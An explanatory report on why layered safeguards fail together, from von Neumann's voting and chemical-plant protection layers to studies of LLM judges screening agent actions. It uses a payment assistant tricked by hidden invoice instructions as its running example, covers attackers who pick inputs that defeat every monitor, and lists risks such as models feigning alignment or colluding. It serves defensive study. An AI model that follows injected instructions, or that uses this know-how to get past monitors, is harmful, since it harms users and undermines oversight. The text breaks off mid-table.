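3η² − 2η³.

If three independent copies each err 10% of the time, exactly two are wrong in 2.7% of cases and all three in 0.1%, so a majority vote errs 2.8% of the time. A majority vote among three such groups, using nine copies in all, would err about 0.2% of the time.

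Voting helps only if the voters are right more often than not. If three voters each err half the time, their majority also errs half the time. If each errs 60% of the time, the majority errs about 65% of the time, which is worse than relying on one voter.

The vote also needs a device to count it, and that device can fail too. Claude Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, compared this to the old question of who will watch the watchman. If the voting device itself errs with probability ε, the error of the whole becomes

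ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

When three independent voters each err 10% of the time, their majority errs 2.8% of the time. If the device that takes the majority errs 1% of the time, the error rises to 3.7%. If it errs 10% of the time, the error rises to 12.2%, which is worse than using a single voter and no device. Von Neumann showed that if voting devices err one time in six or more, the result of repeated voting approaches chance, however accurate the original inputs were. No arrangement of this kind can be more reliable than its last device.

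Von Neumann solved part of this problem, but his solution required many more components. His first general design roughly tripled the number of parts for each extra step in the calculation, and he called it impractical. In his second design, a bundle of wires carries each signal, and the signal counts as "yes" if nearly all the wires are on. The result therefore no longer depends on a single final device. In an example Shannon gives, each component errs once in 200 operations, and using 60,000 components in place of one reduces the error rate to 10⁻²⁰.

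Even then, von Neumann had to preserve independence deliberately. When one wire splits into three, all three carry the same signal, so a vote among them can't correct an error. His design shuffles the wires between stages so that each voting device receives signals from different sources. Three identical copies of a language model reading the same invoice would tend to make the same mistakes, and shuffling their answers wouldn't fix that.

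A relay is a switch that an electric current opens and closes. Moore and Shannon (1956) showed in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays* that enough relays in the right arrangement can make a circuit as reliable as the designer likes, however unreliable each relay is. Each relay must still be more likely to close when it should than when it shouldn't, because its position would carry no information if both were equally likely.

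A relay can fail by staying open when it should close or by closing when it should stay open. Two relays in a row reduce unwanted closing, because both must close before current can flow, but they make the circuit more likely to stay open when it should close. Two side by side have the opposite effect. Combining the two arrangements can reduce both errors. Suppose a relay makes each kind of error 10% of the time, and a designer replaces it with two side-by-side branches of two such relays each. The circuit then wrongly stays open 3.6% of the time and wrongly closes 2% of the time. If the designer replaces each of those four relays with another group of four, the figures fall to about 0.5% and 0.08%.

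The wiring in this circuit combines the relays, so no separate device is needed to count votes, though the calculation assumes that the wires never fail. Drăgoi, Cowell and colleagues, in *How Reliable are Compositions of Series and Parallel Networks Compared with Hammocks?*, estimate that von Neumann's approach needs 100 to 1,000 times as many extra parts.

Engineers have often used a combining device that they trust more than the parts it combines. A NASA patent assumes that its logic elements never fail, since they are much more reliable than the amplifiers whose signals they compare. Lyons (1962) proposed redundancy as a supplement to reliable parts and simple designs, not as a replacement for either. This is a reason to have a short piece of ordinary software combine the verdicts of the payment assistant's filters. If another language model made the final decision, no later device would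 catch its errors.

### The price in refused requests

Each added layer can stop more harmful attempts, but it can also block more harmless requests. Suppose three filters each wrongly refuse 2% of harmless requests, and any one of them can block a request. If their errors are independent, all three approve a harmless request 0.98³ = 94.1% of the time, so together they refuse 5.9%, or fewer if they tend to refuse the same ones. Ten such filters with independent errors would refuse about 18%.

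The bank can combine the filters using a different rule. The table below assumes that each filter misses 10% of harmful requests, wrongly refuses 2% of harmless ones, and errs independently of the others.

| Rule for blocking a request | Harmful requests that get through | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| A single filter objects | 10% | 2% |
| Any of three filters objects | 0.1% | 5.9% |
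| At least two of three object | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| All three object | 27.1% | 0.0008% |

The majority rule does better than a single filter in both columns. Letting any filter block a request protects best, but it is almost three times as likely as a single filter to turn away an honest customer. Which rule is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and on how rare attacks are. With 100,000 harmless requests and ten harmful ones, letting any filter block would protect about one more customer from harm than a single filter would, and would refuse about 3,900 more harmless requests.

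In the simulation by Darapaneni and colleagues, the two classifiers together wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests. The dual-model design doesn't add to that figure in the simulation because it limits permissions rather than judging whether requests look suspicious. However, it requires running a second model and securing the channel between the two models.

### What safety engineers will credit

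Chemical plant designers also want to multiply the failure probabilities of safeguards such as valves, alarms and automatic shutdown systems. Many of them first use layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. According to *LOPA*, a guide from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), they take one cause and one consequence at a time, such as a stuck valve that leads to an overflowing tank, and decide which safeguards count against that chain of events.

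Engineers Ireland, a professional body, lists four requirements for an independent protection layer:

- It must be specific, which means that it prevents the hazardous event in question.
- It must be independent, so that the performance of other safeguards doesn't affect it.
- It must be dependable, meaning that it reduces the risk by as much as its stated failure probability implies.
- It must be auditable, so that people can inspect and maintain it.

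AIChE adds that a layer must be independent of the initiating event, the fault that starts the trouble. If a tank overflows because its control system failed, an alarm that relies on that system does not count as an independent layer, even if it has worked in every drill.

GE's *Safeguards and IPLs*, a manual for the company's safety software, applies the tests to an alarm for low liquid level in a vessel. The alarm shares no connections or hardware with the controller whose failure starts the scenario. Staff can inspect it, it measures the level directly, and it is available at least 90% of the time. It therefore qualifies as an independent layer, but only when combined with an operator who responds. Engineers Ireland also counts alarms only if they leave the operator enough time to act.

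Engineers express the credit as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that a layer fails when it is needed. A layer that just meets the 90% threshold may fail one time in ten, so it reduces the frequency of the accident by a factor of ten. iFactory's vendor guide *LOPA Layer of Protection Analysis for Oil and Gas Facilities* gives a range from one failure in ten demands for the weakest layers to one in 100,000 for the strongest automatic safety systems. These are rough orders of magnitude from a field where safeguards mostly protect against faults rather than opponents looking for a gap.

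Suppose a stuck valve would overfill a tank once every ten years. With an alarm and operator that together fail one time in ten, and a separate automatic shut-off that fails one time in 100, the tank should overflow about once in 10,000 years. If the company will accept only one overflow in 100,000 years, it needs to reduce the frequency by another factor of ten. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) describes how engineers turn such a shortfall into a required failure probability for a further safety system.

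The method became prominent in Britain after the 2005 fire at the Buncefield fuel depot, which began with an overfilled tank. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, from the Health and Safety Executive, records that a task group of industry and regulators suggested the method as a more consistent way to decide how dependable protective systems should be. The tests still require judgement. Primatech, a safety consultancy, warns that mistakes in applying them are common and a safeguard may qualify in one scenario but not in another.

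### Testing the payment assistant

The bank can apply the same tests to its payment assistant. The initiating event is that the model follows a hidden instruction in an invoice, and the consequence is that the customer's money reaches the thief. The bank has to consider the €9,000 and €1,900 payments separately, because different layers apply to them.

| Layer | Credit against a €9,000 payment | Credit against a €1,900 payment |
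|---|---|---|
| Model's trained refusal | None, since its failure starts the scenario | None, for the same reason |
| €2,000 cap for new recipients | Yes, if the assistant cannot change it | None, since the cap allows the payment |
| One-day hold | Does not apply | None by itself |
| Monitor and staff, using the hold | Does not apply | Yes, if together they work at least 90% of the time |
| Insurance | None, since it does not stop the payment | None, for the same reason |

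The cap passes all four tests against the larger payment. It stops this kind of transfer and doesn't depend on how the model interprets the invoice. The bank can test it with trial payments and inspect the rule. The cap would lose its independence if the assistant could add the thief's account to the customer's list of known recipients, because the software would no longer treat the account as new.

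The hold, the monitor and the staff amount to a single layer against the smaller payment, since all three have to work to stop it. A monitor that compares account numbers with the bank's records can count as independent, but a second language model that reads the same invoice probably can't.

Suppose the monitor misses one fraudulent payment in ten, and staff fail to act in time on one alarm in ten. A fraudulent payment goes through if either the monitor or the staff fail, just as thieves get into a vault if either entrance fails. Even with a hold that never fails, the layer therefore misses 19% of fraudulent payments. Multiplying the two failure rates would give 1%, but that wrongly assumes a payment gets through only if both fail. Because the layer stops only 81% of fraudulent payments, it falls short of the 90% threshold and gets no credit. The bank would have to reduce both failure rates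 to about 5% to qualify.

Suppose 1,000 invoices a year contain hidden instructions to pay €1,900, and the model follows 30% of them. The hurried designer would expect three thefts, worth €5,700. With a combined miss rate of 19%, there would be 57 thefts, worth €108,300, even if the monitor and staff failed independently of the model.

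## Why layers fail together

The calculations for the payment assistant have so far assumed that the layers fail independently. But an invoice that deceives the model may also be harder than usual for the scanner to recognise. If so, the number of invoices that get past both depends on how strongly the failures are correlated.

### The cost of a correlation

To measure the correlation, write down a 1 for every harmful attempt that a layer misses and a 0 for every attempt it stops. Two layers produce two columns of ones and zeros, and the correlation between the columns is known as φ (phi). It is 0 if the layers fail independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same attempts. If p₁ and p₂ are the separate miss rates, then

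joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the product of the two miss rates, and the second is the correction for failing together. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attempts and φ is 0.43, close to what one recent study measured for pairs of AI monitors. The joint miss rate is then 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.09 = 0.049, or 4.9%, almost five times the 1% expected if the layers failed independently.

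The same correlation raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the layers are better. If each layer missed only 1% of attempts, the joint miss rate would be 0.01% under independence but about 0.44%, or 44 times as high, with φ at 0.43. An owner who has reduced each layer's miss rate will therefore underestimate the joint rate by a larger factor if they assume independence.

The invoice scanner misses 10% of tampered invoices, and the bank's model misses 30%. If their failures are independent, 30 of 1,000 tampered invoices get through both. With a fairly modest correlation (φ) of 0.3, 71 get through. The correlation can't reach 1 because the model fails more often than the scanner, so it must sometimes fail alone. The maximum is about 0.51, at which the model follows the instruction in every invoice the scanner misses and all 100 get through.

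### One cause that disables every layer

The simplest explanation for layers failing together is a common cause. Suppose a vault's alarm signal, camera feed and guardroom telephone all run through one cable. A burglar who cuts it disables three layers at once, however reliable each is otherwise.

Reliability engineers often describe this with the beta-factor model. It splits a layer's failures into those that affect only that layer and those that affect every layer at the same time. The Greek letter β stands for the shared fraction. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, describes it as the probability that a common cause disables the other channels too. For n layers with the same miss rate p, the joint miss rate is approximately

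βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ.

If each layer misses 10% of attempts and a tenth of those misses have a common cause, then all the layers miss 1% of attempts (βp) because of that cause. With two layers, about 1.8% of attempts get past both, and with three, about 1.1% get past all of them. More layers of the same kind would bring the figure closer to 1% but never below it, because the common cause would defeat them all. To get below 1%, the owner has to make the common cause rarer or add a layer that it doesn't affect.

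The model is crude, since a real cause might disable only two layers out of five. But some shared weaknesses do affect every layer at once. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes one in software that processed records from two satellite catalogues, CelesTrak and GCAT. The software checked its results along two separate paths, but both imported the same constants for interpreting the catalogues' status codes. If the constants misinterpreted a code, both paths made the same mistake, and comparing their results could not reveal it.

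The software had produced 769 apparent findings. In 640 of them, CelesTrak recorded an impact or landing, while GCAT had a code for a transition, usually a docking or an attachment to another object. No check had flagged the problem, and the errors were discovered only because the results seemed weak enough to prompt a second look at the data. Checking them against GCAT's own page of definitions eliminated most of the 769. That page helped because it did not depend on the software's constants. A third path that imported the same constants would have agreed with the other two.

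The payment assistant could have a similar weakness. If its cap for new recipients and its monitor use the same list of known accounts, anyone who can add the thief's account to that list can defeat both layers. Both could fail this way even if each had passed every test the bank ran on it separately.

### Hard cases are enough

Layers can also fail together without sharing any component, just because some cases are harder than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed this in 1985 for computer programs that separate teams had written to do the same job, but their argument applies equally to cameras, guards and invoice scanners.

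Suppose half of all tampered invoices are crude, and a scanner misses 2% of them. The other half are skilful forgeries, and it misses 18% of those. Its overall miss rate is 10%. A second scanner, built separately, has the same miss rate for each kind of invoice. Within each kind, the scanners fail independently, so 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the crude invoices and 0.18 × 0.18 = 3.24% of the skilful ones get past both scanners. Overall, 1.64% of tampered invoices get past both, compared with the 1% that multiplying the scanners' overall miss rates would give.

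The first scanner changes the mix of invoices. Skilful forgeries make up half of the original invoices but 90% of those the first scanner misses. The second scanner therefore misses 16.4% of the invoices that reach it, although it would miss only 10% if the bank tested it alone.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes the general result as a covariance. Let q₁(x) be the chance that the first layer misses attempt x, and q₂(x) the chance that the second layer does. If chance failures on any given attempt are independent, then

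joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + Cov(q₁, q₂).

The covariance is positive if the same attempts tend to be difficult for both layers, and zero if difficulty doesn't vary for one of them. When each attempt is equally difficult for both layers, as it is for the two scanners, the covariance is the variance of that difficulty. In the example, the two rates are eight percentage points above and below the average, so the variance is 0.08² = 0.0064. Adding this to 0.01 gives 0.0164 again.

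With two layers, varying difficulty and a common cause can look almost alike, but they differ more as the owner adds layers. The table compares the two for layers that each miss 10% of attempts.

| Number of layers | Independent failures | Common cause, β = 0.1 | Half the cases at 2%, half at 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 1.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.29% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 0.009% |

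If layers fail together only because some forgeries are harder to detect, each new scanner still catches 82% of the skilful forgeries that reach it, so adding more remains worthwhile. If a common cause is responsible, three layers already achieve most of what any number could. An owner who has tested only two layers together could easily mistake one situation for the other. In an intermediate case, some forgeries may defeat this kind of scanner every time, which limits how far adding more of them can reduce the failure rate, just as a common cause does.

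An input that is hard for one layer to catch may be easy for another. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory to programs that people develop by deliberately different methods. According to Ghanem, they concluded that this forced diversity can, in principle, make joint failure less likely than if the programs failed independently. Suppose one scanner misses 2% of crude invoices and 18% of skilful ones, while another layer misses 18% of the crude ones and 2% of the skilful ones. With equal numbers of each type, each layer misses 10% overall, but together they miss only 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.36%, about a third of what independence would give.

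The advantage of combining two layers depends on each being strong where the other is weak. A scanner that looks for hidden text and a monitor that checks account numbers might meet this condition, since small, pale type makes hidden text harder for the scanner to detect without affecting the monitor. Two scanners that look for hidden text are less likely to meet it, even if a bank buys them from different companies.

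### Separately written programs

This theory mattered to software engineers because of N-version programming, in which several teams write programs to the same specification and the system accepts the answer that most of the programs give. This is von Neumann's majority vote with programs in place of machine parts. Engineers hoped that teams who didn't talk to each other would make different mistakes.

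John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in a 1986 experiment. At two universities, 27 graduate and undergraduate students each wrote a Pascal program to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to check a set of radar points against 15 geometric conditions and combine the results into a decision. The students didn't communicate about the work. Their programs had to pass 200 test cases to qualify. Knight and Leveson then ran them on a million random cases and compared every output with that of a reference program.

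The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports that a later analysis traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of fault, particularly in the geometric calculations. The students had never seen each other's work, but they had read the same specification and had similar training, and they tended to make mistakes at the same difficult points.

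Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. They used 23 language models in five agent systems and asked for a program in each of three languages, which gave 69 attempts. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 qualifying tests. On the million random cases, 27 of those made no errors, while the worst failed 10,469 times.

If the programs had failed independently at their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 115 cases. They failed together on 429. The gap was wider within each language. Among the 13 Pascal programs, there would have been about three shared failures if they had failed independently, but there were 419.

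One geometric mistake accounts for much of this. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is between 5 and 13, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

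Changing the programming language did little to prevent shared failures, because the mistake was in the geometry. Ron and colleagues could calculate a correlation for 146 pairs of programs in different languages, and in 81 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Using a different agent system didn't reliably help either.

Majority voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68% of the groups made no errors, compared with 56% of the single programs. Part of this improvement came from outvoting one very bad program; the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. But when two of the three programs make the same mistake, they outvote the one that is right, and the worst group still failed 419 times.

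The experiment covers one specification from the 1980s and one program from each combination of model, agent system and language. Some of the shared failures came from ambiguity in the specification, which a careful owner might be able to remove.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used a much wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models solve 224 contest-style programming problems, each with a precise specification and a single correct behaviour, in five programming languages. They then measured how much a majority vote improved on the average program and divided this by the improvement that independent failures would have given.

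Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the possible improvement, and groups of five 44%. With five programs, average reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91. It would have risen to about 0.95 if the programs had failed independently. Groups from a single model achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement. Mixing models helped more than mixing languages or changing the prompts. Nogueira and colleagues inspected the faults by hand and found that programs failing on different tests often had the same underlying mistake.

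Their measure can't separate shared mistakes from differences in difficulty. It treats every test for a problem as equally hard, so tests that are hard for all the programs count as correlation. The distinction may not matter much to someone combining programs, since the lost reliability is the same. It matters for deciding what to do next, because a new kind of model might avoid a shared mistake but still fail a hard test.

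### Checks on an AI agent's actions

Yang measured layers that can each stop an attack, which aren't quite the same as programs that vote on an answer. These layers were checks that an AI agent's proposed action, such as deleting a company's database or publishing a password, must pass before the software carries it out.

The test used 1,119 written examples, of which 560 were labeled dangerous enough to block, 379 harmless and 180 deserving a warning. One layer was a set of 174 rules, each a text pattern that the software looks for in a proposed action. The other four were language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, and Haiku, Sonnet and Opus from Anthropic. Each layer received the proposed action and could allow it, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review.

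Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have gotten past both judges, but 5.2% did (29 of 560), which gives a φ of about 0.43. The rules missed 13.4%, slightly more than either judge. Yet only 1.3% got past both the rules and Opus, very close to the 1.4% that independence would predict.

To make such results easier to compare, Yang converts them into a number of equivalent layers:

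equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g).

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. The result is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate g, that would produce the observed joint miss rate. For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105, so the count is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 = −2.96 / −2.25, or about 1.32. The second judge added the equivalent of about a third of an independent layer. For the rules and Opus, the count is 2.06.

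If two layers with equal miss rates always failed together, they would count as one layer. With unequal miss rates, the minimum count is higher than one, because the better layer stops some attempts that the other misses. Yang therefore reports the minimum alongside each count. The minimum was 1.00 for Haiku and Opus and 1.06 for the rules and Opus, so unequal miss rates can't explain the difference between the two pairs' counts.

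The results also depend on whether a person is available to stop the actions that a judge sends for review. Those actions count as caught if someone is available and as missed if not. The table gives results for both cases.

| Layers combined | Dangerous actions missed, with a reviewer | Equivalent layers | Dangerous actions missed, without a reviewer | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 1.32 | 35 | 1.32 |
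| Haiku, Opus and Sonnet | 26 | 1.47 | 32 | 1.46 |
| All four judges | 5 | 1.79 | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.06 | 7 | 2.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.25 | 2 | 2.77 |

Adding Sonnet to the other two Anthropic judges caught only three more dangerous actions. Opus combined with a list of text patterns missed far fewer than the three judges did. GPT-5.5 seems a very valuable addition if a reviewer is available, but it sent 47 dangerous actions for review. Its own miss rate was 1.4% if those count as caught and 9.8% if they count as missed. A company with no reviewer, or one overwhelmed by alarms, would be wrong to rely on the lower figure. The counts for the larger combinations are rough, since they depend on as few as two missed actions.

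Testing each layer separately would have misled the owner about which one to improve. When Yang added a set of rules for cloud computing, the rule layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting review as a miss. But combining the improved rules with any three of the judges caught no more dangerous actions than before, because the judges were already catching what the new rules caught.

### Different companies, similar mistakes

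Yang's results give only weak evidence that judges from different companies fail more independently. Combining GPT-5.5 with the Anthropic models seemed at first to work slightly better than combining the Anthropic models with each other. But about half of that advantage disappeared when review counted as a miss, and differences in how Yang collected GPT-5.5's answers could account for some of the rest.

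Yang then tested a judge from a third company, DeepSeek, with better records of which model had answered. When review counted as a miss, pairing it with each of the other four judges gave between 1.26 equivalent layers (with GPT-5.5) and 1.34, about the same as two judges from one company. Yang found no evidence, among the pairs with good records, that using different companies helps.

Ghanem's explanation is that language models from different companies are trained in similar ways on overlapping collections of public text, so they may classify similar things as normal. This is a problem for verification standards that define independence by organisation. IEEE 1012, for example, asks for technical, managerial and financial independence. Two companies could meet all three requirements while licensing the same model, and both would miss whatever that model tends to miss.

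Ghanem also cites research by Shashwat Goel and colleagues which found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. If that continues, replacing both the assistant and its monitor with better models could reduce each one's miss rate while increasing the correlation between their misses. The joint miss rate could then rise or fall, depending on which effect was larger. Ghanem's broader claim, that AI systems which write, defend and test software will all fail together, is still a hypothesis that nobody has tested across all three roles.

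The judges in Yang's study may also have missed the same actions because those actions were hard to judge. Suppose a fifth of the dangerous actions were hard enough that each judge missed them half the time, and neither judge ever missed the rest. Even without shared training, two judges would each miss 10% and together miss 5%, close to the measured figures. Yang tried to estimate how much of the correlation came from difficulty, judging an action's difficulty by how many of the other layers got it wrong. The estimate ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which layers Yang used and how review counted, so we can't tell from these data how much a judge with very different training would help.

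### How far the result for rules can be trusted

The rules and the judges probably fail differently because the rules match text and the judges interpret it. Yang's figures agree almost perfectly with what independence would predict, but they may make the rules look somewhat better than they are.

The rules' developers had already used most of the examples to improve the rules. They had tuned the rules on one collection of 300 examples and added more rules after finding gaps with another collection of 630. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each collection. They missed 52.9% in the remaining 189 examples, which covered less familiar areas such as cloud accounts and network settings. Even if those misses were independent of a judge's, the rules would still let through about half of the dangerous actions the judge missed.

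Yang also tried another team's collection, in which the rules and all three Anthropic judges had assessed 558 risky commands. Every layer missed most of them. On a scale where 0 means that two layers fail together as often as their miss rates allow and 1 means that they fail independently, pairing the rules with a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, while pairing two judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19. Adding the rules to a judge was still better than adding a second judge, but the rules and the judge clearly missed the same commands more often than independent layers would.

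Even on the original examples, Yang did not establish that the rules and judges were independent. Finding no significant correlation may only mean that the sample was too small to reveal one. A stricter test checked whether the odds of a judge missing an action changed by less than a factor of two when the rules had missed it, and none of the four pairs passed. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the data were compatible with anything from a threefold decrease in the odds to a tenfold increase.

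The study has other limitations. Yang also developed the rule system and has published other reports on it, although the study discloses its withdrawn conclusions and failed tests. The service answered 50 of the 112 batches meant for Opus 5 with an older version of Opus, usually without any visible sign. Nobody in the study was trying to defeat the layers. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, so a count of two equivalent layers is weak evidence of how the pair would do against such an attacker.

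Despite these limits, the difference between the two kinds of pair is fairly convincing. It appeared again when Yang collected the Anthropic judges' answers with fixed model versions, and the DeepSeek judge showed the same pattern. This gives the bank another reason to prefer its check on account numbers to a second language model, even if the model did better when the bank tested each separately. The bank would still have to make sure the check recognised the payments it was meant to stop.

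### Alignment techniques with shared weaknesses

The studies so far measured failures that people could count. Developers also hope to layer techniques against failures that nobody has yet observed, such as a highly capable AI system causing a catastrophe. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether the main techniques for making AI systems behave as intended would fail under the same conditions. They compare seven:

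- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards the answers that people rate highly.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another AI system to give the ratings, following principles that people have written.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a less capable supervisor to train a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
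- Debate has two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- Representation engineering looks for patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes the model's behaviour by adjusting them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification has a person divide a hard task among weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined result.

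The table covers seven conditions that might make each technique fail. It is arranged by condition, so techniques that share a weakness appear together.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't or can't accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
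| Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
| AI systems collude with each other | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes wider misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
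| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | All except Scientist AI | None |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share nearly all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai attribute this to their shared basic method of training a model on a large body of text and then adjusting it using feedback. These techniques also cost the least to use. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses, but a company that adopted either might fall behind its competitors. Commercial pressure may therefore lead companies to combine cheap layers that are likely to fail together.

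Debate and representation engineering look more promising as a pair. In the table, bad generalisation from training is the only condition that may defeat both. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them, but acknowledge that nobody knows whether debate works in practice.

The comparison relies heavily on judgement, and Dung and Mai describe it as exploratory. Some of their reasoning doesn't match their summary. In the summary, they rate iterated amplification as not vulnerable to feigned good behaviour or collusion, but in the text they say that the systems working on parts of a task may be prone to both. If the text is right, the technique has four weaknesses instead of two. They also conclude in the text that advances in capability could cause Scientist AI to fail, but mark this as unclear in the summary.

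Counting shared weaknesses can't give a joint miss rate either. An entry in the table means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing if the condition arises. Two techniques could share five weaknesses that hardly ever matter and still fail together less often than two that share one weakness that is almost certain to matter. Dung and Mai don't estimate how likely the conditions are or how often a technique would fail under them, so φ and β can't be calculated.

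They also compare only techniques that shape a system through training, design or changes to its internal workings. They leave out monitoring, safety testing and rules about how people use the system, and suggest that these are promising additional layers because they work so differently.

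## An attacker who chooses where to strike

A miss rate describes the attempts used to measure it, and an attacker can send different ones. The invoice scanner in the earlier example misses 10% of an even mix of crude and skilful forgeries. A thief who learns that skilful forgeries get through more often will send only those, and the scanner will miss 18% of them. If he finds one forgery that always gets through, he can send it to every customer, and the scanner will miss every copy until somebody notices.

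Testing two layers together doesn't remove this problem. In Yang's study, only seven of 560 dangerous actions got past both the text rules and the Opus judge. An attacker who knew which seven would try only those.

Attackers can also keep trying. Suppose a thief sends 1,000 different invoices, and each has an independent 0.3% chance of getting past every layer. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. If one does, he knows which one worked and can use it again.

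### Probability and deliberate attacks

Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that probability applies to deliberate attacks, although some security engineers reject it because attackers act on purpose. Intent explains how a break-in comes about, but the owner still doesn't know when the next one will come or whether it will succeed, and the attacker doesn't know exactly what the owner has installed. Both can express how strongly they believe something as a probability, even for an event that will happen only once.

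Littlewood and Strigini accept that attackers affect what an owner should measure. Before anyone has found a hole, the useful quantity is the time until the first successful intrusion. Afterwards, intruders may exploit the hole intensively until the owner closes it, so a first year without intrusions is a poor guide to the week after a discovery. Vandalism by large crowds produces plenty of data, but statistics are almost no help in predicting a single attack by a hostile government. Littlewood and Strigini therefore value probability more for comparing designs than for forecasting how many attacks will succeed.

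They also address a common objection to redundancy, that anyone who can defeat one copy of a defense can defeat two. Their example is the internet's 13 root name servers, which sit at the top of the system that translates names into addresses. An attacker who had to destroy all 13 buildings, or guess a separate password for each server, would need roughly 13 times the effort of attacking one. But if all the servers run software with the same hidden flaw, breaking into 13 takes hardly more effort than breaking into one. And if one corrupted server can corrupt the rest, each additional server gives the attacker another way in.

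Littlewood and Strigini want designers to go further than keeping layers separate, and to make each layer strongest against the attacks most likely to get through the others. They call this tailored diversity. Suppose the layers fail independently within each type of attack. Then

joint miss rate = s₁p₁q₁ + s₂p₂q₂ + …,

where s₁ is the share of attacks that are of type 1, and p₁ and q₁ are the two layers' miss rates on that type. The owner can improve the miss rates, but the attacker chooses the shares. The table applies the formula to two pairs of layers from the earlier examples. Every layer in it misses 10% of an even mix.

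| Share of forgeries that are skilful | Two scanners that each miss 2% of crude and 18% of skilful forgeries | One such scanner and a layer with the opposite strengths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04% | 0.36% |
| Half | 1.64% | 0.36% |
| All | 3.24% | 0.36% |

A thief who sends only skilful forgeries almost doubles the joint miss rate of the two similar scanners, but gains nothing against the tailored pair. An owner facing an adaptive attacker, one who studies the layers and changes the attack to suit them, should therefore judge a pair by its highest joint miss rate for any type of attack. This requires separate miss rates for each type, and Littlewood and Strigini found that testers of intrusion detectors rarely published them.

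The calculation can be wrong if the list of types is incomplete. If some skilful forgeries defeat both layers every time, they form a separate type with a joint miss rate of 100%, and the thief needs to find only one of them.

### Three questions about joint failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, distinguish three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Can an attacker defeat each layer separately, using an attempt designed for that layer?
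- Do two layers fail on the same input?
- What does an attacker achieve against the assembled system?

In this example, the bank tests four attempts to make the payment assistant send €1,900 to a thief. It tests each one against the scanner alone, the model alone and the two together.

| Attempt | Scanner alone | Model alone | Scanner followed by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Misses | Stops | Stopped |
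| B | Stops | Misses | Stopped |
| C | Stops | Stops | Stopped |
| D | Misses | Stops | Gets through |

When the layers are tested separately, attempt A defeats the scanner and attempt B defeats the model, but no attempt defeats both. Attempt D still gets through the full system because this scanner converts every document to plain text before passing it to the model. The model would have refused the original document, whose odd formatting made it look suspicious, but it follows the plain-text version. Someone who multiplied or compared the separate test results would have expected the system to stop all four attempts.

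If the scanner passed documents on unchanged, the system would stop D, even though the two middle columns would be the same. If the model also missed A, both layers would fail on the same input, and an attacker could still defeat each layer separately. None of the three answers can be worked out from another.

### Seven safeguards and two attackers

Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to answer all three questions for seven safeguards around a language model. They used 100 harmful requests from a public collection and two automated attackers that knew which safeguard they faced. One was a search program that tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request, and the other was a language model that tried a median of 24. Each attacker made three separate runs. The table gives the share of attempts that drew a harmful answer from Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023.

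| Safeguard | What it does | Search program | Attacking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% |
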